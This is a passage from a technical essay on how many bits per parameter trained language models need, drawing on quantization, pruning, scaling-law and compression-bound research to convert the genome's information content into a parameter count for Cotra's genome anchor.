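| 16-bit | 16 | 3.75e8 | −0.30 |
| 16-bit, compressed without loss | 10.6 | 5.7e8 | −0.12 |
| 4-bit, one scale per 32 weights | 4.5 | 1.3e9 | +0.25 |
| 4-bit | 4 | 1.5e9 | +0.30 |
| 3-bit | 3 | 2e9 | +0.43 |
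| Ternary | 1.58 | 3.8e9 | +0.70 |
| 1-bit | 1 | 6e9 | +0.90 |

The rows with few bits per parameter are based on the assumption that a low-bit network works as well as an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. This is roughly true at 4 bits but false at 1 bit, so the last two rows need a correction.

### Why a 16-bit file is a poor guide

The two 16-bit rows are the only ones that put the count below Cotra's, and there is a good reason to ignore them.

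Developers commonly store language models in a 16-bit format called BF16, which has one bit for a number's sign, eight for its exponent (roughly, its size) and seven for its remaining digits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found that recent models use only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents, and that the eight exponent bits carry only about 2.6 bits of information. *ZipServ* (2026) measured 2.57 to 2.74 bits per exponent in models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and calculated that an exact copy of a BF16 model needs about 10.6 bits per parameter.

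Nearly all of the 10.6 bits record which digits the parameters happen to end in, which makes 10.6 a questionable description length, even though nobody can reproduce these networks exactly with many fewer bits. *LCT* (2026), a paper on compressing networks during training, works out the same quantity for random numbers drawn from a bell curve and gets 10.46 bits. Training normally starts from random numbers, so an exact copy of a network that has learned nothing takes almost as many bits as an exact copy of a finished one.

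### Spending a fixed number of bits

The genome anchor requires estimating how many parameters a fixed number of bits amounts to. Engineers with a fixed amount of memory have much the same problem. They can run a model with 30 billion parameters at 8 bits each or one with 60 billion at 4 bits each, and want to know which is better.

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *The case for 4-bit precision*, ran more than 35,000 experiments on existing models with between 19 million and 176 billion parameters. They rounded the parameters to widths from 3 to 8 bits and tested the models on four tasks that involve completing text or common-sense reasoning. For a fixed total number of bits, performance improved steadily as the width fell from 16 bits to 4 and the number of parameters rose to match. At 3 bits performance got worse again, and the largest models in two of the families fell almost to chance.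 They concluded that 4 bits was almost universally the best width. Their scales add 0.25 bits per parameter, so at 4.25 bits each the genome converts to 1.4e9 parameters.

This result was about rounding networks after training. Researchers have since made much more use of quantization-aware training, in which the network runs with rounded parameters during training so it can adapt to them. Training keeps a more precise copy of each parameter, adjusts that copy, and rounds it again at the next step. The low bit width therefore applies to the finished network, not to the precise copies used in training. That seems acceptable for the genome anchor, since a genome is also a finished product.

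With this kind of training, the best width for a fixed total of bits has fallen. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoQ*, compared widths from 1 to 4 bits, tuning the methods separately for each, and found that 2-bit, ternary and 3-bit networks generally beat 4-bit ones of the same file size. For example, a 2-bit model with a billion parameters scored 1.8 points higher than a 4-bit model with 600 million, despite its smaller file. *QuEST* (2025) still puts the best width at around 4 bits, slightly ahead of 3, but it also rounds the activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes while it runs. A network's description doesn't include its activations, so this test is harder than is necessary for the genome anchor.

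Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, went furthest. They trained three models whose parameters take up about the same amount of memory, 7.8 gigabytes, on the same 150 billion tokens:

| Benchmark | 4 billion parameters, 16-bit | 12 billion, 4-bit | 31 billion, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
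| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 15.2 | 18.3 |

Both narrow models beat the 16-bit one on all twelve benchmarks in the study, and the 1-bit model was best on most of them.

Comparing file sizes ignores the fact that the 31-billion-parameter model does roughly eight times as much arithmetic per token as the smallest one. The larger model was also trained on only about five tokens per parameter, against almost 40 for the 16-bit model, and this experiment doesn't show whether its lead would last through much longer training. The "1-bit" label also understates the storage, because each block's scale brings the width to 1.25 bits, and the embedding table and the output layer stay at 16 bits. If the file is about 7.8 gigabytes, that comes to 2 bits for each of the 31 billion parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, a genome converts to 3e9 parameters, half of what the label suggests.

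### How much a narrow parameter is worth

The 31-billion-parameter model performed better because it had nearly eight times as many parameters. This helps when memory is limited, but it complicates the conversion. Cotra's formula for the number of training examples assumes ordinary parameters. If it takes three 1-bit parameters to match one ordinary parameter, then putting 6e9 1-bit parameters into the formula overstates the size of the network.

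Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, give a way to exchange one for the other. They trained 465 language models in total, with various widths for the parameters and other parts of the network. The fits used models of 30 to 220 million parameters, and they checked their predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion. Their starting point is a standard formula for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

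Loss = A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Loss falls as either N or D grows, but never below E. Kumar and colleagues found that they could account for narrow weights by replacing N with an effective parameter count:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−k/γ))

Here k is the width in bits, and γ is a constant that measures how sensitive the network is to rounding. The bracket is close to 1 when k is large, so extra bits eventually stop helping. When k is small, each bit removed lowers the bracket by more than the previous one did.

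The fitted value of γ is about 2.67, which makes an 8-bit parameter worth 95% of a full-precision one, a 4-bit parameter 78%, and a 3-bit parameter 67%. These percentages are approximate because the formula leaves out a small offset included in the fit. A 4-bit network would need about 1.3 times as many parameters to match a 16-bit one.

The paper also warns that if the weights, activations and stored attention data are all trained at the same precision, going below 4 bits would require models more than four times larger. Lowering the precision of each reduces the effective parameter count by some factor, and the three factors multiply. Only the weights belong in a network's description, and lowering their precision alone carries a milder penalty. The paper's recommendation of 7 to 8 bits also assumes that all three share the same precision, and it minimizes training compute rather than the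 number of bits in the trained network, so it doesn't support Cotra's 8 bits per parameter.

Maskey and colleagues fitted the same formula to larger models (0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters) and to widths down to 1 bit, which Kumar and colleagues hadn't covered. They tried two kinds of rounding. With evenly spaced values γ came out at 3.71, and with values chosen to fit each network's own parameters it was 3.32. From these we can work out how many narrow parameters replace one 16-bit parameter, and so how large a 16-bit network the genome's bits could describe:

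| Format | Bits, with scales | P in narrow parameters | Narrow parameters per 16-bit one | P in 16-bit parameters | Orders of magnitude from 7.5e8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4.25 | 1.4e9 | 1.4 | 1.0e9 | +0.14 |
| 2-bit | 2.25 | 2.7e9 | 2.0 | 1.3e9 | +0.25 |
| Ternary | 1.83 | 3.3e9 | 2.5 | 1.3e9 | +0.24 |
| 1-bit | 1.25 | 4.8e9 | 3.2 | 1.5e9 | +0.31 |

The correction removes most of the difference between formats. Going from 4 bits to 1 bit more than triples the uncorrected count but raises the corrected count by only half, to twice Cotra's figure.

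As k gets very small, the formula's estimate of the number of bits needed to replace one 16-bit parameter approaches a constant just under γ, about 3.3 bits, which corresponds to 1.8e9 parameters. The formula isn't reliable at widths far below those in the experiments. However, 3.3 bits is close to the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues measured by a different method, using random strings. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though it may be a coincidence.

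### Do ternary and 1-bit models match 16-bit ones?

A fitted curve depends on the methods used to train the networks, and some researchers have claimed much better results for networks with very few bits per parameter. The best known of these are the BitNet models, ternary networks trained from scratch. In a 2024 paper, their developers claimed that ternary networks could match 16-bit networks with the same number of parameters. If that were right, the genome would convert to the full 3.8e9 parameters without correction.

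Liu and colleagues dispute this. They object that the 16-bit models in that comparison were weaker than current ones, and that a similar claim for another family of ternary models rested on an unfair comparison, because the 4-bit rivals had been rounded only after training. In their own tests they started from finished full-precision models and continued training with rounded weights. These are the average scores for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on five common-sense reasoning tasks:

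| Width | Average score |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 74.6 |
| 2-bit | 71.2 |
| Ternary | 69.0 |
| 1-bit | 64.1 |

For comparison, rounding the same model to 2 bits with GPTQ, a popular method that involves no further training, gives 35.9.

At 2 bits and below, the low-bit model was worse than the 16-bit model with the same number of parameters. It is harder to say how many more parameters it would need to match, but we can check roughly against a smaller model. A full-precision Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters averages 69.9 on these five tasks plus one other. If the averages are comparable, the ternary model with 8 billion parameters is about as good as a full-precision one with 3 billion, so it needs about 2.7 times as many parameters. The fitted formula gave 2.5 times.

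At 3 and 4 bits, Liu and colleagues found that models returned to nearly full accuracy after 10 billion tokens of further training, without any extra parameters. The formula is less favourable, predicting that a 4-bit network needs 1.4 times the parameters. The difference may come from when rounding begins. Maskey and colleagues switched to rounded weights after the first 1,000 steps, whereas Liu and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of training, it was best to do about 90% at full precision and only the rest on rounded weights. If 3 bits suffice with no extra parameters, the genome converts to 2e9 parameters, the highest count that seems defensible from quantization without a correction. Benchmarks may miss some of the damage from rounding, though, because Allen-Zhu and Li's networks, which were full of facts, lost most of them when rounded to 4 bits after training.

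The original inference also works better at 3 and 4 bits than below. Liu and colleagues found that the further training changed the weights by 10 to 20% at 3 and 4 bits, and by about 40% at 2 bits or fewer. They suggest that training only compensates for the rounding at 3 and 4 bits, but builds new internal representations at 2 bits or fewer. In that case, we can infer how many bits the original parameters needed from a good 3-bit model, but not from a good ternary model, because the ternary model is a different network that does a similar job.

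Developers have released many models with four bits per parameter or fewer. Georganas and colleagues list ternary versions of Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters, a 20-billion-parameter ternary reasoning model called Maple, and the Bonsai models, which have up to 27 billion. Maskey and colleagues cite the 4-bit Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as a sign that leading developers are moving away from 16-bit weights. These releases show that models with so few bits per parameter are practical at scale, but not that a ternary model is as good as a 16-bit one with the same number of parameters. A developer who wants a small file doesn't need the two to be equally good.

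Longer training may close part of the gap. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026), which examines ternary networks of 60,000 parameters, cites an earlier finding that ternary models gain more from extra data than from extra parameters. The developers of the 2-billion-parameter BitNet model seem to have taken this route, training it on 4 trillion tokens, or 2,000 per parameter. But if a narrow network needs more examples than its parameter count would suggest, then K in Cotra's formula is too low for it, and the extra training compute comes from more data instead of more parameters.

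### Rounding damage and the length of training

Kumar and colleagues found that the number of bits a parameter needs depends partly on how long the network trains.

They trained models of fixed size on more and more data, at 16 bits, and rounded them afterwards. Rounding did more damage to the models that had seen more data. They fitted the increase in loss with:

Damage = C × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−k/0.59)

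where k is now the width after rounding and C is a constant. Damage grows with the training data D, shrinks with the number of parameters N, and rises very quickly as k falls. Each bit removed multiplies it by more than five. Eventually, extra data adds more rounding damage than it removes from the original loss, and from then on further training makes the rounded model worse. Their suggested explanation is that a network which trains for longer compresses more information into its weights, so that disturbing them does more harm.

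According to the formula, with N fixed, ten times as much data multiplies the damage by about 3.2, and k has to rise by 0.59 × ln(3.2), or about 0.7 bits, to offset that. A common rule of thumb, from DeepMind's work on compute-optimal training, is 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times as many, so a network that works with 4 bits per parameter after training at the first ratio would need about 5.4 bits at the second. The genome's equivalent then falls from 1.5e9 parameters to 1.1e9.

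Longer training alone is unlikely to bring networks to Cotra's 8 bits per parameter. Going from 4 bits to 8 would take several hundred thousand times as much data. Kumar and colleagues warn that their constants depend on the architecture and the data, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the constants would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) independently reached a similar result, finding that rounding hurts fully trained models much more than undertrained ones. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping think the damage comes from lowering the learning rate, rather than from longer training as both earlier papers concluded. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually reduce it towards the end of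 training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues rounded hundreds of intermediate versions of public models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In one model, SmolLM3, rounding damage stayed roughly level for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell.

They also trained a 160-million-parameter model on different amounts of data, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run. The rounding damage was about the same regardless of the amount of data. When they repeated the earlier experiment with Kumar and colleagues' schedule, damage grew with the data as before. With a constant learning rate followed by a short decline, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in the 160-million-parameter one. The question isn't completely settled, because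 Kumar and colleagues had also tried a different schedule on their smallest model and the effect had persisted. But the later study covers far larger models and much longer training, and it probably explains most of the damage better.

If so, the bit width at which a network breaks doesn't cleanly measure how much it has learned. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that models trained with a higher learning rate could reach the same loss but degrade less when rounded. Two networks that predict text equally well have presumably learned about the same amount, so the more fragile one doesn't contain more useful information, and its loss simply rises more steeply when its parameters change. Since rounding gives only an upper limit on the bits a parameter needs, the more robust network gives the better estimate, and the extra 1.4 bits for long training may be mostly avoidable.

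It is also unclear which end of this range the genome anchor belongs to. With K around 150, Cotra's formula gives a network of 7.5e8 parameters only two or three training examples per parameter, but each example lasts several subjective years and might contain anything from one useful bit of feedback to millions of tokens' worth of material.

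## Pruning: removed weights and the cost of recording which remain

Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, while pruning removes many parameters altogether. If a network still works after losing half its weights, its original parameters held less information than their number suggested, so the genome's 6e9 bits should be enough to describe a larger network. But the description must also record where each remaining weight belongs. Each remaining weight therefore takes more bits than before, so the genome's bits cover fewer parameters if only those weights are counted.

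### The price of a position

Suppose a network had n weights and k of them survive. To rebuild it, somebody needs the k values and the places where they go. There are n! / (k! (n − k)!) ways to choose k places out of n, and singling out one of them takes as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of that number. When n is large, the standard approximation for factorials simplifies this to:

Position bits ≈ n × H(d), where H(d) = −d log2 d − (1 − d) log2 (1 − d)

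Here d is the share of weights that survive, k/n. H is the binary entropy function, the average information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when the answer is yes with probability d. It equals one bit at d = 0.5, when each weight is as likely to survive as not, and drops towards zero when nearly all the weights stay or nearly all of them go. If each surviving value takes v bits, then:

Bits per nominal parameter = d × v + H(d)

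Bits per surviving parameter = v + H(d) / d

With 4-bit values and 50% of the weights removed, storage takes 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3 bits per nominal parameter, or 6 bits per surviving one. The genome then converts to 2e9 nominal parameters, or 1e9 surviving ones. With 90% removed, recording which weights remain takes H(0.1) = 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 ≈ 0.47 bits per nominal parameter, which brings the total to 0.87 bits per nominal parameter, or 8.7 per surviving one.

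| Removed | Bits per nominal parameter | P, nominal | Orders from 7.5e8 | Bits per surviving parameter | P, surviving | Orders from 7.5e8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1.5e9 | +0.30 | 4 | 1.5e9 | +0.30 |
| 50% | 3 | 2e9 | +0.43 | 6 | 1e9 | +0.12 |
| 75% | 1.81 | 3.3e9 | +0.65 | 7.2 | 8.3e8 | +0.04 |
| 87.5% | 1.04 | 5.7e9 | +0.88 | 8.3 | 7.2e8 | −0.02 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 6.9e9 | +0.96 | 8.7 | 6.9e8 | −0.04 |

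The nominal count rises with more pruning, and at 90% it exceeds the one-per-bit figure of 6e9. The surviving count falls, and it drops below Cotra's 7.5e8 once about 84% of the weights are removed. At that point, recording a surviving weight's position takes 4 bits, the same as its value, so each survivor takes exactly one byte. This match is a coincidence that depends on choosing 4-bit values, and it doesn't support her rate.

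The entropy formula assumes that the positions of the remaining weights follow no pattern. Some networks are pruned so that two of every four consecutive weights are zero, because some Nvidia chips run them faster. There are six ways to choose two out of four, so recording the positions takes log2(6) / 4 = 0.65 bits per nominal parameter instead of 1. The restriction usually makes the network somewhat less accurate.

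Of the pruned rows in the table, the 50% row has the most direct support. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) removed half the weights from OPT-175B, an open language model with 175 billion parameters, and rounded the rest to 4 bits. They noted that this takes as much memory as storing every weight at 3 bits, counting the one bit per original weight that records whether it was kept. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The original model scored 8.35. With the same memory, the pruned 4-bit version scored 8.29 and the version with every weight rounded to 3 bits scored 8.68, so pruning gave a better result than rounding alone for a model of this size.

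### How many weights a network can lose

The evidence for the rows with heavier pruning comes mostly from small image classifiers. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) built on earlier findings that pruning could remove more than 90% of a network's parameters without harming its accuracy. They trained a network of 266,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, removed the smallest 20%, reset the rest to their initial values, and repeated the cycle. With 21% of the weights left, the network learned faster than the original, and with 3.6% left it was still as accurate.

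At that level, with 4-bit values, the genome would convert to 1.6e10 nominal parameters or 5.9e8 surviving ones. Neither figure should count for much, because the original network was far too big for its task. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) make this objection to pruning benchmarks in general in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*. Ordinary networks stop improving early on these benchmarks, so many of their weights can be removed. Language models trained on huge amounts of text keep improving and have fewer weights to spare.

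Frantar and Alistarh's method prunes a language model one layer at a time. It runs 128 passages of web text through the layer, removes the weights whose removal changes the output least, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, without retraining the whole network. Removing 50% of the weights raised perplexity from 27.7 to 36.9 in the 125-million-parameter OPT model and from 10.9 to 11.6 in the 6.7-billion-parameter one. In the two largest models, perplexity fell very slightly. The simplest alternative, removing the smallest weights without compensating, ruined OPT-175B when more than 30% of its weights were removed.

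These results may make pruning look better than it generally is, because developers trained the OPT models on little data for their size. More recent work has mostly used models trained for longer. *UniPruning* (2025) found that removing 70% of the weights with either of two common methods raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude, although its own method kept perplexity within a reasonable range. In its results for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, even removing 50% of the weights, two of every four, lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks from 58% to 51%. On the same model, *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) found that the simpler methods deteriorated rapidly when removing more than 60% of the weights.

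Removing 80% of the weights without retraining breaks even a good recent model. *ROSE* (2026) improved the SparseGPT method by changing the order in which it processes the weights, which lowered the perplexity of the pruned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 203 to 172. The smallest OPT model has a perplexity of 28 without pruning, although the comparison is rough because the two models divide text into tokens differently.

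Gradual pruning does much better. These perplexities are from *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026), whose best method is called ETAPS, except for the unpruned score of the larger model, which Frantar and Alistarh measured:

| Removed | SparseGPT, 125 million parameters | ETAPS, 125 million | ETAPS, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.6 | 27.6 | 14.6 |
| 50% | 37.0 | 30.8 | 14.8 |
| 60% | 58.8 | 35.1 | 16.7 |
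| 70% | 234 | 42.9 | 20.3 |
| 80% | 2,090 | 59.0 | 29.4 |
| 90% | 6,987 | 79.8 | 54.6 |

The larger model loses almost no performance with 50% of its weights removed. At 80% it still has at least 260 million weights but does slightly worse than the unpruned model with 125 million, so training a small model would be a better way to get a network of that size. The break-even point seems to be around 70%, where the pruned model has about 390 million weights left and scores 20.3, against 22.0 for an unpruned OPT model with 350 million.

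The 90% row of the position table describes a network that is much worse than the one before pruning, so it doesn't show that a language model needs only 0.87 bits per parameter. As with 1-bit weights, the count needs a correction for what each parameter is worth.

### What a weight is worth after pruning

Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues worked this out by pruning networks during training instead of afterwards. They trained 48 language models and 112 image models of different sizes, removing none, 50%, 75% or 87.5% of the weights, and fitted the loss with:

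Loss = (a × (1 − S)^b + c) × N^(−β) + (A / D)^γ + E

S is the share of weights removed, N is the number of weights that remain, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are fitted constants. S appears only in the first bracket, which multiplies the term for network size. Pruning therefore acts like a change in the number of parameters, and to a good approximation the effect is the same for every size of network and every length of training. In a test, the formula's prediction was close for a model with 2.3 billion parameters that had 75% of its weights removed, which left nearly seven times as many weights as any network in the fit.

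They then calculated how large an unpruned network would have to be to match a pruned one trained on the same data. When pruning removes 50% of the weights, the unpruned network needs 1.6 times as many parameters as the pruned one keeps. The ratio is about 2.2 at 75% and 2.6 at 87.5%, and the results are nearly identical for language and images.

A surviving weight is worth more than an ordinary one, and a nominal weight, which counts whether or not it was removed, is worth less. In a language model with 75% of its weights removed, each survivor is worth 2.16 ordinary weights. There are four nominal weights for every survivor, so each nominal weight is worth 0.54. Part of the survivor's extra value presumably comes from its position, because the pattern of zeros can itself carry information. With 4-bit values, a survivor takes 7.2 bits to store instead of 4 because its position must also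 be recorded. That is 1.8 times the bits for 2.16 times the value, so the position adds about as much value as the extra bits would suggest, or slightly more.

Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025) followed up on larger models in *Compression Scaling Laws*, using one formula for both pruning and quantization. Like Kumar and colleagues, they multiply the nominal parameter count by a factor, eff, the fraction of an ordinary 16-bit parameter that each compressed parameter is worth. They found an eff of 0.871 with 50% of weights removed, 0.622 with 75% removed, and 0.923 for 4-bit weights. The pruning values are somewhat better than those from 2023, probably because of better training settings. Doubling the training length made practically no difference to the two kinds of compression they checked.

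*Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (Panferov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) tested pruning and quantization together. In about 250 training runs, on models with 30 to 200 million parameters, the two effects multiplied. If pruning makes each parameter worth 0.6 of an uncompressed one and quantization makes it worth 0.9, doing both makes it worth about 0.54. The products matched the measured values to within about 0.01, except at 2 bits, where the networks did worse than predicted.

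Panferov and colleagues also found a way to predict how well a format will work without training a network. They take random numbers from a bell curve, write them in the format, and measure the average squared error. Formats with a smaller error produce better networks, whether the error comes from rounding, from setting small values to zero, or from both. This suggests that eff depends mainly on the format and not on what the network has learned, which is some reason to apply it to a network nobody has built. However, their models were all small and trained on the same collection of web text.

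Multiplying the two effects gives the size of the ordinary network that the genome's bits could match:

| Removed, with 4-bit values | P, nominal | Worth of each | P, ordinary parameters | Orders from 7.5e8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5e9 | 0.92 | 1.4e9 | +0.27 |
| 50% | 2e9 | 0.80 | 1.6e9 | +0.33 |
| 75% | 3.3e9 | 0.57 | 1.9e9 | +0.40 |
| 87.5% | 5.7e9 | 0.30 | 1.7e9 | +0.37 |

The last row uses the 2023 value for pruning because the 2025 paper gives none at that level. This switch probably causes the dip between 75% and 87.5%. Using the 2023 values throughout gives 1.5e9, 1.7e9 and 1.7e9 for the three pruned rows.

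As pruning rises from zero to 87.5% of the weights, the nominal count nearly quadruples and the surviving count halves, but the count in ordinary parameters changes by less than 40%. The value used for 4-bit weights affects that last count about as much as the pruning does. If Maskey and colleagues are right that it takes 1.4 parameters at 4 bits to replace one at 16 bits, the count in ordinary parameters runs from 1.1e9 to 1.5e9 instead.

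### Training the small network from the start

The number of surviving weights could still be the right count if researchers could train the pruned network at its final size from the start, because the removed weights would then never have been needed.

Pruned networks usually don't train well from scratch. Frankle and Carbin quote two earlier papers which found that they reach lower accuracy this way. Their own "lottery tickets" are an exception. A ticket is a small subnetwork that trains as well as the full network, provided that its weights start from the same random values they had in the full network. When Frankle and Carbin kept the ticket's wiring but drew new random values, the digit classifier began to lose accuracy with 21% of its weights left. With the original values, it began to lose accuracy only when 2.9% were left.

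Finding a ticket also requires training the full network first, usually several times. For networks of even moderate size, the remaining weights have to be reset to their values from partway through that training, because their original random values no longer suffice. The ticket therefore starts with some of what the full network learned.

*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) came to the opposite conclusion. It examined structured pruning, which removes whole neurons or channels instead of scattered weights, and found that the resulting small networks did as well or better when trained from new random values. It also found that lottery tickets had no advantage over new random values at the best learning rate. Frankle and Carbin had already found that tickets in deeper networks were sensitive to the learning rate.

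The result makes sense for structured pruning, because removing whole neurons leaves a smaller but otherwise ordinary network. There are no gaps whose positions must be recorded, so the genome converts at 4 bits per parameter to 1.5e9 parameters, the same as without pruning. The finding may not hold for newer methods. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) cites several whose pruned networks beat the same architectures retrained from random values, and it reports the same for its own method.

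Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) provide the most informative recent evidence on scattered weights in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*. They suspected that a ticket's wiring fails with new random values because it no longer lines up with the neurons. Two networks can learn much the same features in different neurons, so wiring that suits neuron 5 in one network might belong at neuron 80 in the other. They trained two full networks, matched up their neurons, and rearranged the first network's wiring to fit the second. The second network was considerably more accurate with the rearranged wiring than with the original, particularly when few weights were left. But it still did poorly from truly random values and, like the tickets, had to start from values taken partway through training. The method also requires training two full networks to get one small one.

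The sparse models behind the scaling laws don't show that a small network can train alone either. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues start each run with all the weights and remove some between 25% and 75% of the way through training. In Panferov's experiments, the program chooses which weights to keep at every step, so a removed weight can return later. Standard methods stop updating a weight while it is out. Panferov and colleagues tried a version that kept updating the smallest weights while they were out, and at some levels of pruning this raised the worth of the network's parameters by more than 20%. Apparently, weights that don't appear in the finished network can still help to train it.

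On balance, the claim that pruned networks are hard to train from scratch is true when the remaining weights are scattered, which is also the only case where recording their positions takes many bits. The claim is false for structured pruning, but those extra bits aren't needed there. Neither case supports using 7e8 surviving weights as the count in the training formula.

### The count that the training formula needs

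For a pruned network, P in the formula should be the size of the ordinary network it matches, which is the count in the last table. As with low-bit weights, this is because the constants that link P to the number of examples come from ordinary networks. Taken literally, Cotra's definition of P points to the nominal count instead.

The 2025 paper by Frantar, Evci and colleagues reaches the same conclusion for language models. If its formula is right, the best amount of training data for a compressed network is eff times the amount for an uncompressed network of the same nominal size. A network with 75% of its weights removed should get 62% of the uncompressed network's data, rather than the 25% implied by counting only the remaining weights.

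Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *The Journey Matters*, which gives a partial check. They propose measuring a model's size by its average number of parameters over training, so a weight removed halfway through counts as half a weight. They pruned a model with 138 million removable weights to four levels. For each level, they trained an unpruned model whose size equalled the pruned model's average, on the same number of tokens. Each pair finished with similar losses, and the result held in a repeat with more than a billion parameters. Pruning during training therefore saved no computation for a given quality, but it left a smaller final network.

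For the pruning schedule in the 2023 scaling laws, the average can be compared with the fitted worth of each nominal weight:

| Removed | Average count, as a share of nominal | Fitted worth of each nominal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 87.5% | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The two methods agree closely at 75% removed and differ by up to 40% elsewhere. Using the average count, and ignoring any loss from rounding to 4 bits, the genome converts to 1.4e9 parameters at 50% removed, 1.8e9 at 75% and 2.6e9 at 87.5%. The last figure is probably too high, because the average depends on how long the extra weights stayed in the network, not on what they contributed to the finished one. The choice between the two methods changes the count by less than 0.2 orders of magnitude, whereas the choice between nominal and surviving parameters changes it by 0.9 at 87.5% removed.

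## Compression bounds that imply far less than one bit per parameter

Quantization and pruning reduce the number of bits needed to store a trained network's weights, but the total still grows with the number of weights, no matter how little the network has learned. At 4 bits per parameter, a billion-parameter network trained on a single page of text takes 4 billion bits. But anyone could rebuild it from the training program, the random seed used to set its initial weights, and the page of text, which together probably take less than a million bits.

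Descriptions of this kind reflect what a network has learned, and they can take far less than one bit per parameter. At 0.1 bits per parameter, the genome would convert to 6e10 parameters, 1.9 orders of magnitude above Cotra's 7.5e8. At 0.01 bits, it would convert to 6e11, 2.9 orders of magnitude above her figure. No other evidence from network weights could change the count that much. Whether this evidence should change it depends on how well the networks with such short descriptions work, and on which of their numbers count as parameters.

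### Why a short description guarantees anything

Researchers looked for very short descriptions of huge networks to explain why these networks work on new data. A generalization bound is a mathematical guarantee that a network's error on new data won't be much worse than its error on the training data.

Suppose we fix a code for writing networks as strings of bits before we look at the data. At most 2^L networks then have a description of L bits. A bad network can do well on the training examples by luck, but the chance of this shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. With few short descriptions and many examples, probably none of the bad networks with short descriptions got lucky. So if a network has a short description and does well in training, it is probably good. For a suitable code, the bound is:

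True error ≤ training error + Δ × √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

L is the length of the network's description in bits, n is the number of independent training examples, Δ is the range of possible errors on one example, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

A network with 124 million parameters at 4 bits each has a description of about 5e8 bits. With ten million training documents and an error between 0 and 1, the last term would be 4.1. Such a bound is called vacuous because it guarantees nothing, since the error can't exceed 1 anyway. A description of a million bits would reduce the term to 0.19, but that allows only 0.008 bits per parameter.

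### A language model in a few thousandths of a bit per parameter

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, got descriptions short enough by restricting training. Their main experiment used the smallest GPT-2 design, which has 124 million parameters. The weights start at random values that anyone can regenerate from a seed, and training can change them only through LoRA adapters. Training adjusts only a much shorter list of numbers, w, and a fixed random formula computes every number in the adapters from w. Near the end, training also rounds the numbers in w to a small number of levels, and a standard method then compresses them. The description of the whole network is the compressed w plus a few settings.

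This method, SubLoRA, gave the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, but the compressed network performed poorly. It needed 10.53 bits to encode each token of new text, compared with 4.35 for an ordinary network of the same design and 15.62 for random guessing. Its perplexity was nearly 1,500, equivalent to choosing among that many equally likely tokens, compared with about 20 for the ordinary network. The compressed network's output was often ungrammatical, and the bound on its accuracy guarantees only that it predicts at least 3.6% of next tokens correctly.

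The published bounds allow a rough estimate of the compressed network's description length. The bound is 1.6 bits per token above the loss on new text for the compressed network and 66 bits above it for the ordinary one, or 42 times as much. The penalty in the formula grows with the square root of L, so the compressed description should be something like 42², or 1,700, times shorter. If the ordinary network took 2 to 4 bits per parameter, the compressed one took about 0.001 to 0.002. At 0.002 bits per parameter, the genome would convert to 3e12 parameters, 3.6 orders of magnitude above Cotra's count. The estimate ignores some smaller terms in the bound, and Δ may differ between the two networks. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, say only that the compression was greater than 100 times and that it "cripples model performance".

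That loss of performance is one reason not to use the rate. The conversion is supposed to give the size of a network that works, and a far smaller ordinary network could presumably match this one. The other reason is that training adjusted only the entries of w, not 124 million separate numbers, so P in Cotra's formula would be the length of w. If each entry takes around 4 bits, the genome converts to 1.5e9 parameters, the same as for an ordinary 4-bit network.

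SubLoRA is a small example of the kind of design that the literal genome anchor calls for, and its poor results with a random formula are consistent with Cotra's doubts about finding a good one.

### The guarantee can manage with more bits

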